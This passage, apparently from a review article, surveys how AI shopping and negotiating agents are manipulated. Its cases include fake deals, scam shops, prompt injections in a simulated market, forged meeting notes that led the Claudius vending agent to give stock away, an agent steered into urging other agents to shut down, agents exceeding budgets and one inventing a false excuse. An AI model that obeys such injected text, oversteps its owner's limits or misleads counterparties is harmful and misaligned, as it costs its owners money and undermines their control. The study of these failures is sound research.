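Researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 large, but the standard deviations here are probably smaller than they would be for 50 different people, because they measure how much baskets vary across 50 runs of one agent with one budget. The fall was about a tenth of the whole scale, which is noticeable but smaller than "two standard deviations" suggests.

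The researchers don't claim that the models felt anxious. A likely explanation is that the training text contains many descriptions of stressed people eating comfort food. If so, the effect may be weaker for purchases that people don't associate with stress, such as printer paper. Whatever the explanation, a seller might get agents to buy more crisps by having them read about an ambush first.

### Fake bargains and fake shops

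The most recent result is a trade-press report, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026). In a Christmas shopping test, nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. A columnist's report is weaker evidence than the academic experiments, but the gap between zero and 42% is too large to be chance.

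Chatbots also have trouble recognising fake shops. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study by the company Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as ones impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there and 9% warned against it. These chatbots were advising people, who could still check the site themselves, whereas an agent that pays as soon as it finds a shop gives them no chance to do so.

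### Do newer models resist better?

Comparing models from one company gives a rough idea of progress. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in 2025.

| Test | GPT-4o | Newer OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Took the default basket (people: 88%) | 100% | GPT-5: not significantly different from people |
| Missed a slightly lower price | 25% | GPT-4.1: about 9% |
| Missed a rating 0.1 higher | 72% | GPT-4.1: about 15% |
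| Fell for a trap on a generated website (people: 31%) | 79% | GPT-5: 71% |

The newer models improved most on tests where everything needed for the right answer was in front of them or easy to find, and much less on pages designed to mislead. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that deliberate "thinking" reliably makes models' choices more rational, which fits the first three rows. More reasoning helps an agent weigh information correctly, but if the information is false, such as the claim that the air fryer would soon be gone forever, the agent may only reason from it at greater length.

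Preferences for particular positions are not clearly weakening. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A seller who had learned to exploit the old preference would have had to find a new tactic, but the agents' owners were no better protected.

The fake-deal test suggests that the choice of model mattered a great deal even in late 2026. It doesn't show how the models compare with people, and both studies with human groups used models from 2025 or earlier. Those studies suggest that by 2025 the best agents were catching up with people at resisting simple nudges but were still about twice as easy to trick as people on manipulative websites. It is not yet known how the agents on sale at the end of 2026 would compare with people on those websites.

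### False beliefs and odd preferences

These experiments measure bad or strange choices, only some of which involve a false belief. The agent that thought an air fryer was a bargain because of its invented original price had a false belief, and so, presumably, did a chatbot that recommended a fake shop as genuine. Correct information should change these choices, so a seller who exploited them would be misleading the agent.

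A preference for a position, such as the third column, is different. GPT-4.1 can choose the product at the top left without believing anything false, so there may be nothing to correct. The agent may have learned that shops put their best products first, which is often true. That might explain a preference for the top of a list, but not why Gemini preferred the third column or why an update reversed its preferred row. Allouah and colleagues also told the agents to ignore position, and it made little difference, so the preference looks more like a quirk of the program than a judgement about the products.

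Badges fall in between. The researchers assigned them at random, so they contained no information about quality, but the agents could not have known that. Treating an "Overall Pick" badge as evidence of quality was a sensible inference, although it was wrong here. When the researchers told agents to ignore position and prioritise price, the effect of the badge shrank substantially, while some preference for position remained. One would expect this if the badge worked partly through a judgement that the agent could revise.

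The distressing stories seem to have changed what the agents acted as though they wanted, without giving them any false information about food. On the account of manipulation as trickery, desires and emotions can be faulty as well as beliefs, so a crisp seller who planted such a story might still count as manipulating the agent. That depends on whether observers can attribute desires to the agent as they attribute beliefs, and a steady shift across 2,250 runs gives them some reason to.

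An owner can protect an agent from forming false beliefs by giving it better information. If the agent favors products because of their position, the owner needs a different remedy, such as showing it the same products in several orders and buying a product only if the agent chooses it consistently.

### The newsroom shop

Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a vending machine business, first in its own San Francisco office and then in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) summarises the newsroom trial, based on the newspaper's December 2025 report. Nearly 70 journalists dealt with Claudius through a workplace messaging service, and twice they persuaded it to cut all its prices to zero. The first time, they convinced it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they gave it forged notes of a meeting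 at which the board had supposedly suspended the authority of the AI system supervising Claudius. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which it gave away. By the end it had lost more than $1,000.

The forged notes are a clear case of causing a false belief. Claudius would presumably have restored the prices if Anthropic had told it that the meeting never happened. The same notes might have fooled a human shop assistant until she checked with her manager, and most people would say the journalists had manipulated her.

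The appeal to communism is harder to classify. Claudius may have come to believe something false about its own history, or it may have started playing a part that the journalists had offered it. One test would be to remind it, through a source it trusted, that its owner had set up the shop to make a profit. If it started charging again, it had probably given the stock away because it misunderstood its job. If it agreed but still gave everything away, the conversation would have come closer to overwriting its instructions.

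A human assistant would be very unlikely to give away the stock for this reason, and an ordinary vending machine couldn't, because it has no input for political arguments. The journalists' approach worked only on an agent that knew what communism was and could change its behaviour in response to a conversation about it. Broad knowledge lets a language-model agent recognise some tricks that would fool a narrow agent, but it also gives a manipulator more ways to influence it.

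The shop is only an example, because the journalists could try as many approaches as they liked and no human shopkeeper faced the same customers. Claudius also made strange mistakes without being tricked. During the earlier trial in Anthropic's office, it invented details about the business and said it would turn up the next day in a blazer and a red tie. But the two price cuts followed directly from what the journalists told it, and its owner could have prevented both with a much simpler program that refused any sale below cost, whatever the customer said.

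## Language-model agents persuading and bargaining with each other

Human journalists talked Claudius into giving away its stock. Fewer experiments have put language-model agents on both sides of a deal, and their results are harder to interpret because one agent can lose money to another for different reasons. Someone may have told the winning agent to use a trick, or the agent may have found the trick itself while pursuing a profit. It may also have just bargained better, which isn't manipulation.

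### False claims in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which every customer and business had its own agent. They ran one version with 33 customers and 99 businesses and another with 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with the restaurants' agents, received proposals with prices and paid for one. In a second set of markets, customers' agents bought contractors' services.

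The researchers measured a customer's gain from a purchase as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price, *V* is the value of getting what she asked for, and *F* is 1 if the order meets all her requirements and 0 if it misses any. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If those items usually cost $20, a customer who pays $18 for the right order gains $22, and one who pays $18 at a restaurant without outdoor seating loses $18.

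The agents could shop competently. When the researchers gave them the three best matches for each request, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain.

To test resistance to manipulation, the researchers wrote five kinds of misleading text into businesses' descriptions:

- invented awards and certificates;
- invented reviews and customer numbers;
- false warnings that rival businesses were unsafe;
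- a simple prompt injection, which posed as an instruction to choose this business; and
- a stronger one, which posed as an emergency notice about the rivals.

They then counted how many payments, out of a possible three, the business using each tactic received.

| Buyer's model | Effect of the tactics |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little, except from the stronger injection in the restaurant market |
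| GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | Injections often captured every payment, and false claims also attracted extra payments |
| Qwen3-14B | Unclear, because it seldom managed to pay anyone |

The newer and larger models resisted better here, whereas Cuvin and colleagues found that more capable models fell for more traps on websites. The content of the lies may explain some of the difference. Each buyer's agent had to meet a list of requirements at the lowest price, and no customer asked for an award-winning restaurant, so an agent could believe the award claim and still ignore it. A false claim that the restaurant had outdoor seating would have been a harder test, because an agent that believed it would have had good reason to buy.

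The experiment is also better evidence about buyers than about sellers, because the researchers put the false claims in the descriptions beforehand. The businesses' agents did not think of the claims or decide to use them. In this respect, the claims were much like the tricks that people plant in web pages and listings.

The payment counts don't show whether agents that avoided the rivals believed the emergency notice and were misled, or simply obeyed it because it overrode their instructions.

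### Taking the first offer

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the false claims, but in some conditions both it and GPT-4o accepted the first proposal they received every time. Across all the models, Bansal and colleagues found that buyers' agents chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

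A business could profit from this by answering quickly and charging more. If the customer in the $20 example accepts a first offer of $26 when a $17 offer is about to arrive, she loses $9. The fast business has not misled her agent, and probably hasn't manipulated it. If telling the agent that two more offers are coming makes it wait, it had wrongly assumed that nothing better was coming, but the business did not cause that assumption.

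Customers also did worse when they had more choice. When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more businesses that are a poor match, whose offers may arrive first. A seller that can't compete on price might therefore benefit from filling the list with near-duplicates of its own business.

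### Strong and weak bargainers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models act as buyers' and sellers' agents and bargain over real products, from electronic devices to houses. The researchers gave both agents the retail price. They gave the wholesale cost, estimated by GPT-4o, only to the seller's agent, and the buyer's budget only to the buyer's agent. The agents took turns making offers for up to 30 rounds.

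The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong bargainer and compared deals on the same products when one side used a weaker model, to work out how much money a weak agent costs its owner.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from retail price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
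| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Owners of weak buyer agents paid up to about 2% too much, while owners of weak seller agents received 9.5% less on average. The buyers had less to lose because two strong agents settled only about 6% below the retail price, so a buyer agent that never haggled would have cost its owner roughly 6%.

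The 9.5% is the fall in what buyers paid, although the researchers describe it as lost profit. The sellers' costs did not fall with it, so their profit fell by a larger percentage. If a shop buys a laptop for $400 and sells it for $434 instead of $480, its revenue drops by about 9.5% and its profit by more than half. However, the average payment in these deals was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties probably dominate the percentages.

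The price alone is not enough to tell whether the stronger agent manipulated the weaker one. A seller's agent can get $480 for a laptop by politely refusing every lower offer, or by inventing another buyer who is about to pay. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) distinguish the two by measuring agents' honesty as well as how well they bargain. They judge honesty by whether an agent discloses information, withholds it or uses it to mislead, and compare cases where both sides know everything, one side knows more, or neither is sure.

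*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compared 216 people, several language models and statistical programs in the same trading games. The statistical programs gained the most. They did so by making aggressive proposals that favored themselves and tolerating frequent refusals, which is ordinary hard bargaining.

### Giving away the budget

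One pattern in Zhu and colleagues' experiment comes closer to manipulation. The buyers' agents had instructions not to reveal their budgets unless necessary. Sellers' agents asked for the budget, often early in the conversation, and many buyers' agents told them. The sellers' agents then based their price on the budget, even when it was higher than the retail price, and the buyers' agents accepted.

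Suppose a laptop retails for $480 and Ana lets her agent spend up to $576. The seller's agent asks what she can afford, Ana's agent answers "$576", and the seller's agent quotes $560. If Ana's agent accepts, she pays $80 more than the retail price, even though her agent had that price from the start.

Since the agent already had the correct information, it is hard to say what false belief the seller gave it. The agent may have started judging offers against $576, in which case a reminder of the retail price just before payment should change its answer. If it accepts $560 despite the reminder, it is bad at bargaining. The sellers' agents were trying to get the highest price, and asking about budgets is an obvious way to do that, so the tactic may have emerged from that goal.

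DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay in this way, but all the others did to some extent when the budget was high. Buyers' agents also bargained less when they had more to spend. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budgets. An owner could protect herself against both problems by giving her agent a lower limit than she can afford.

That works only if the agent respects the limit. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in almost 12% of cases, and as a seller it accepted less than the wholesale cost in almost 8%. Some other agents kept demanding discounts after the seller had named a final price, until they ran out of rounds.

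### Haggling over colleagues' belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market for 69 of its employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then did all the bargaining without consulting them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

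Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals did not count. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants did not know this, so Anthropic could compare what happened to the same item with different agents.

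An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. Someone whose Haiku agent sold five things and bought five would have been about $26 worse off than with an Opus agent. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Some price differences were much larger. A lab-grown ruby, for example, sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku.

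The participants did not notice, and on a fairness scale where 4 was even-handed, they gave deals by Opus and Haiku average ratings of 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about a third of the time.

They also had a better chance of noticing than most owners would, because they could compare four sets of results. Ana would see only one laptop and one price. A person who can't tell that a better agent would have got her $30 more for a ruby is also unlikely to notice that someone tricked her agent out of $30.

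Most of the gap between Opus and Haiku seems to come from Opus bargaining better. But when an employee named Rowan asked for an agent that talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, the agent made something closer to an emotional appeal. It told a seller's agent that it had walked until its boots had holes in them and that a bike would turn everything around. An Opus agent that had asked $75 for a broken folding bike came down to $65. When Haiku represented the same seller, the same buyer got the bike for $38.

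If the story of hardship lowered the price, the agent playing the cowboy used faulty sympathy to get a discount, which the trickery account would count as manipulation. But the agent also pointed out real faults in the bike and proposed a compromise, which could have lowered the price without any story. Rerunning the negotiation without the holes in the boots would show whether the story mattered. Either way, the style was Rowan's idea, so this would be an instructed tactic. It was probably also a joke that the other participants would have enjoyed.

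Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with an employee's dog, apologised for a delay and volunteered the false excuse that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the role of a person chatting online. The excuse doesn't seem to have gained the agent anything, so under the definition that Kenton and colleagues borrowed from animal signalling, it was an error rather than deception.

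### Who thought of the trick?

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, which then took part in over 180,000 negotiations. According to the Swedish news report *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), one agent used prompt injection to try to get the other side's agent to disclose private information.

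That attack would be serious in a real negotiation, because a seller's agent that learned Ana would pay up to $560 could refuse any lower offer. Like other injections, though, it might work by overwriting the agent's instructions rather than by misleading it. People wrote the agents' prompts, so the tactic may have come from a human competitor rather than the model.

Competitors could also choose their agents' tone. According to MIT Sloan, where the researchers worked, aggressive agents sometimes got good terms but more often caused an impasse, while warm agents kept the other side talking. Warm agents also had to argue for their own interests, and warmth may matter less when the other side has no alternative. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to an earlier MIT Sloan article (2026), and some of those suppliers may have few other customers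 of that size.

In an experiment at Harvard Business School, AI agents each started with $500 and a small stock of snacks, and had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints. In some runs, four agents competed in the same market and could email their rivals (Harvard, 2026). This gave each agent a motive and a means to mislead its rivals, even if nobody suggested it. Eugene Soltes, one of the researchers, instead emphasises that the agents showed the same short-sightedness and biases as people under similar constraints.

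Byrd's trading program is a clearer case of manipulation emerging from a profit goal, because the researcher rewarded only profit and the program learned to spoof. But it learned from thousands of trades, whereas a language-model agent can pick up a sales trick from its training text and use it in its first negotiation. That makes it harder to say where the agent's trick came from. An agent that invents a rival bidder may have worked out that the lie would get it a better deal, or it may be imitating the many salespeople in books who do the same.

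### Persuasion within a group

Agents also try to change each other's minds when they are supposed to be cooperating. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an experiment in which Anthropic gave each agent in a group some evidence that the others lacked. The shared evidence supported the wrong choice, and the private evidence supported the right one.

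For example, five agents might be choosing between two laptops for an office. All five know the same three good things about the first laptop, and each also knows a different good thing about the second. If they discuss only what they all know, the first laptop wins three to none, but if they also share what each knows alone, the second wins five to three. According to the post, more intelligent models did better at this kind of task, and the groups that failed did so in much the same ways as groups of people.

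An agent that persuades others by revealing what it knows has not manipulated them. The experiment matters here because the readiness to be persuaded that lets agents learn from a colleague who is right can also lead them to follow one who is wrong. The post mentions another experiment in which some of an agent's sources were colluding. According to the post, the number of sources and the proportion colluding should have varied independently, because otherwise it's hard to tell which affected the result.

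Collusion can mislead an agent even if it knows how reliable each source is. Suppose a buyer's agent starts with even odds that a laptop is sound, and three other agents say that it is. If each is right 80% of the time and they judged independently, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If all three are repeating what one of them said, the odds are only 4 to 1. A buyer's agent that wrongly assumes they judged independently will be over 98% sure when it should be 80% sure. Like the seller who hid nine failed tests, the three agents benefit because the buyer's agent is wrong about how they produced their evidence.

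One defence is to have an agent outside the discussion make the decision. When Anthropic had a team of agents search for security flaws in software, the agents reviewed each other's findings, but a separate arbiter agent decided which ones were new and valid. An arbiter that examines only the findings is less likely to be swayed by the team's enthusiasm, but it also becomes the one agent that a manipulator needs to deceive.

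### From one agent to the next

*Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week trial in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had their own email accounts, persistent memory and control of a computer. Some researchers acted as ordinary users and others as attackers. In one case, an outsider used an agent's guidance document to steer it, and the agent then tried to get other agents to shut down.

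The outsider targeted the first agent and used it to reach the others. The first agent may have mistaken the outsider's additions for its owner's wishes and passed them on in good faith, as an employee might forward a forged memo. In that case, only the outsider was trying to manipulate the other agents, even though every message they received came from an agent they knew. On Klenk's account, however, the first agent could also be a manipulator if it chose its words for their effect rather than to give the others a reason.

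Another agent that shut down would count as misled only if it believed its owner wanted it to. Some agents might shut down at anyone's request, since some in the trial also obeyed people who weren't their owners.

The trial documented unsafe practices spreading between agents in other cases as well. How far a practice spreads depends on how many agents each affected agent contacts and how often those agents comply. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that every affected agent contacts five new ones and each complies with probability *q*. Each affected agent then affects 5*q* more on average, so the number of newly affected agents grows at each step if *q* is above 20% and dies out if it is below. A modest drop in compliance, say from 25% to 15%, could therefore protect most of the agents in a large group. The researchers were looking for failures, so their eleven case studies don't show how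 common such failures are.

### Rules for agents that negotiate

Developers have begun to consider how their agents should treat each other. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, says the company is working on norms for negotiations between models and declined to comment. The questions it is weighing include how often an agent should check with its user and how far it should distrust the other side's agent.

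Lawyers are a useful model because they have duties to the other side even though they don't work for it. Ana would not want her agent to tell a seller that she could pay $560, but she might accept a rule against inventing a rival seller, particularly if the seller's agent had to follow the same rule. However, each owner does best if every agent except her own is honest.

However, agents may lose little by showing restraint. In September 2026, 201 Anthropic employees traded books through Claude agents. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also help everyone get a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Haiku with Opus improved results about six times as much. 凤凰网科技 reports that some of the cooperative agents accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone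 would get one. In the earlier market, aggressive instructions had made no statistically significant difference to prices or sales.

These results suggest only that an owner gives up little by asking for a considerate negotiator rather than a ruthless one. They may not extend to dishonesty, which is different from ruthlessness. Colleagues swapping books have little reason to cheat each other, but with larger sums at stake, a well-chosen lie could be worth far more than 0.02.

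How suspicious an agent should be is harder to settle. A source told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic wants agents to be wary without becoming "paranoid", and the laptop example suggests where the limit might be. Suppose some sellers run the stress test ten times and report only a pass, while the rest run it once and report whatever happens. If a fifth of sellers cheat, a reported pass still means an 81% chance that the laptop is sound, and Ana gains about $46 on average by buying at $480. Buying stops being worthwhile only when more than about 56% of sellers cheat. An agent that rejected every report from a seller's agent would avoid the dishonest ones but usually leave Ana worse off.

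Anthropic has also considered having users sign a document stating the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this document to a power of attorney. The document could help a court decide whether an agent had exceeded its authority, but it would not help Ana recover money from a seller who had misled an agent acting within its authority.

*Project Swap* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that American stockbrokers must look for the best available price and pass a licensing exam, and suggests that agents may need similar requirements, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients. The test of understanding could matter more than any rule about conduct. After a five-minute chat, an agent agreed with its owner about which of two books was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about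 their owners, not because they traded badly.
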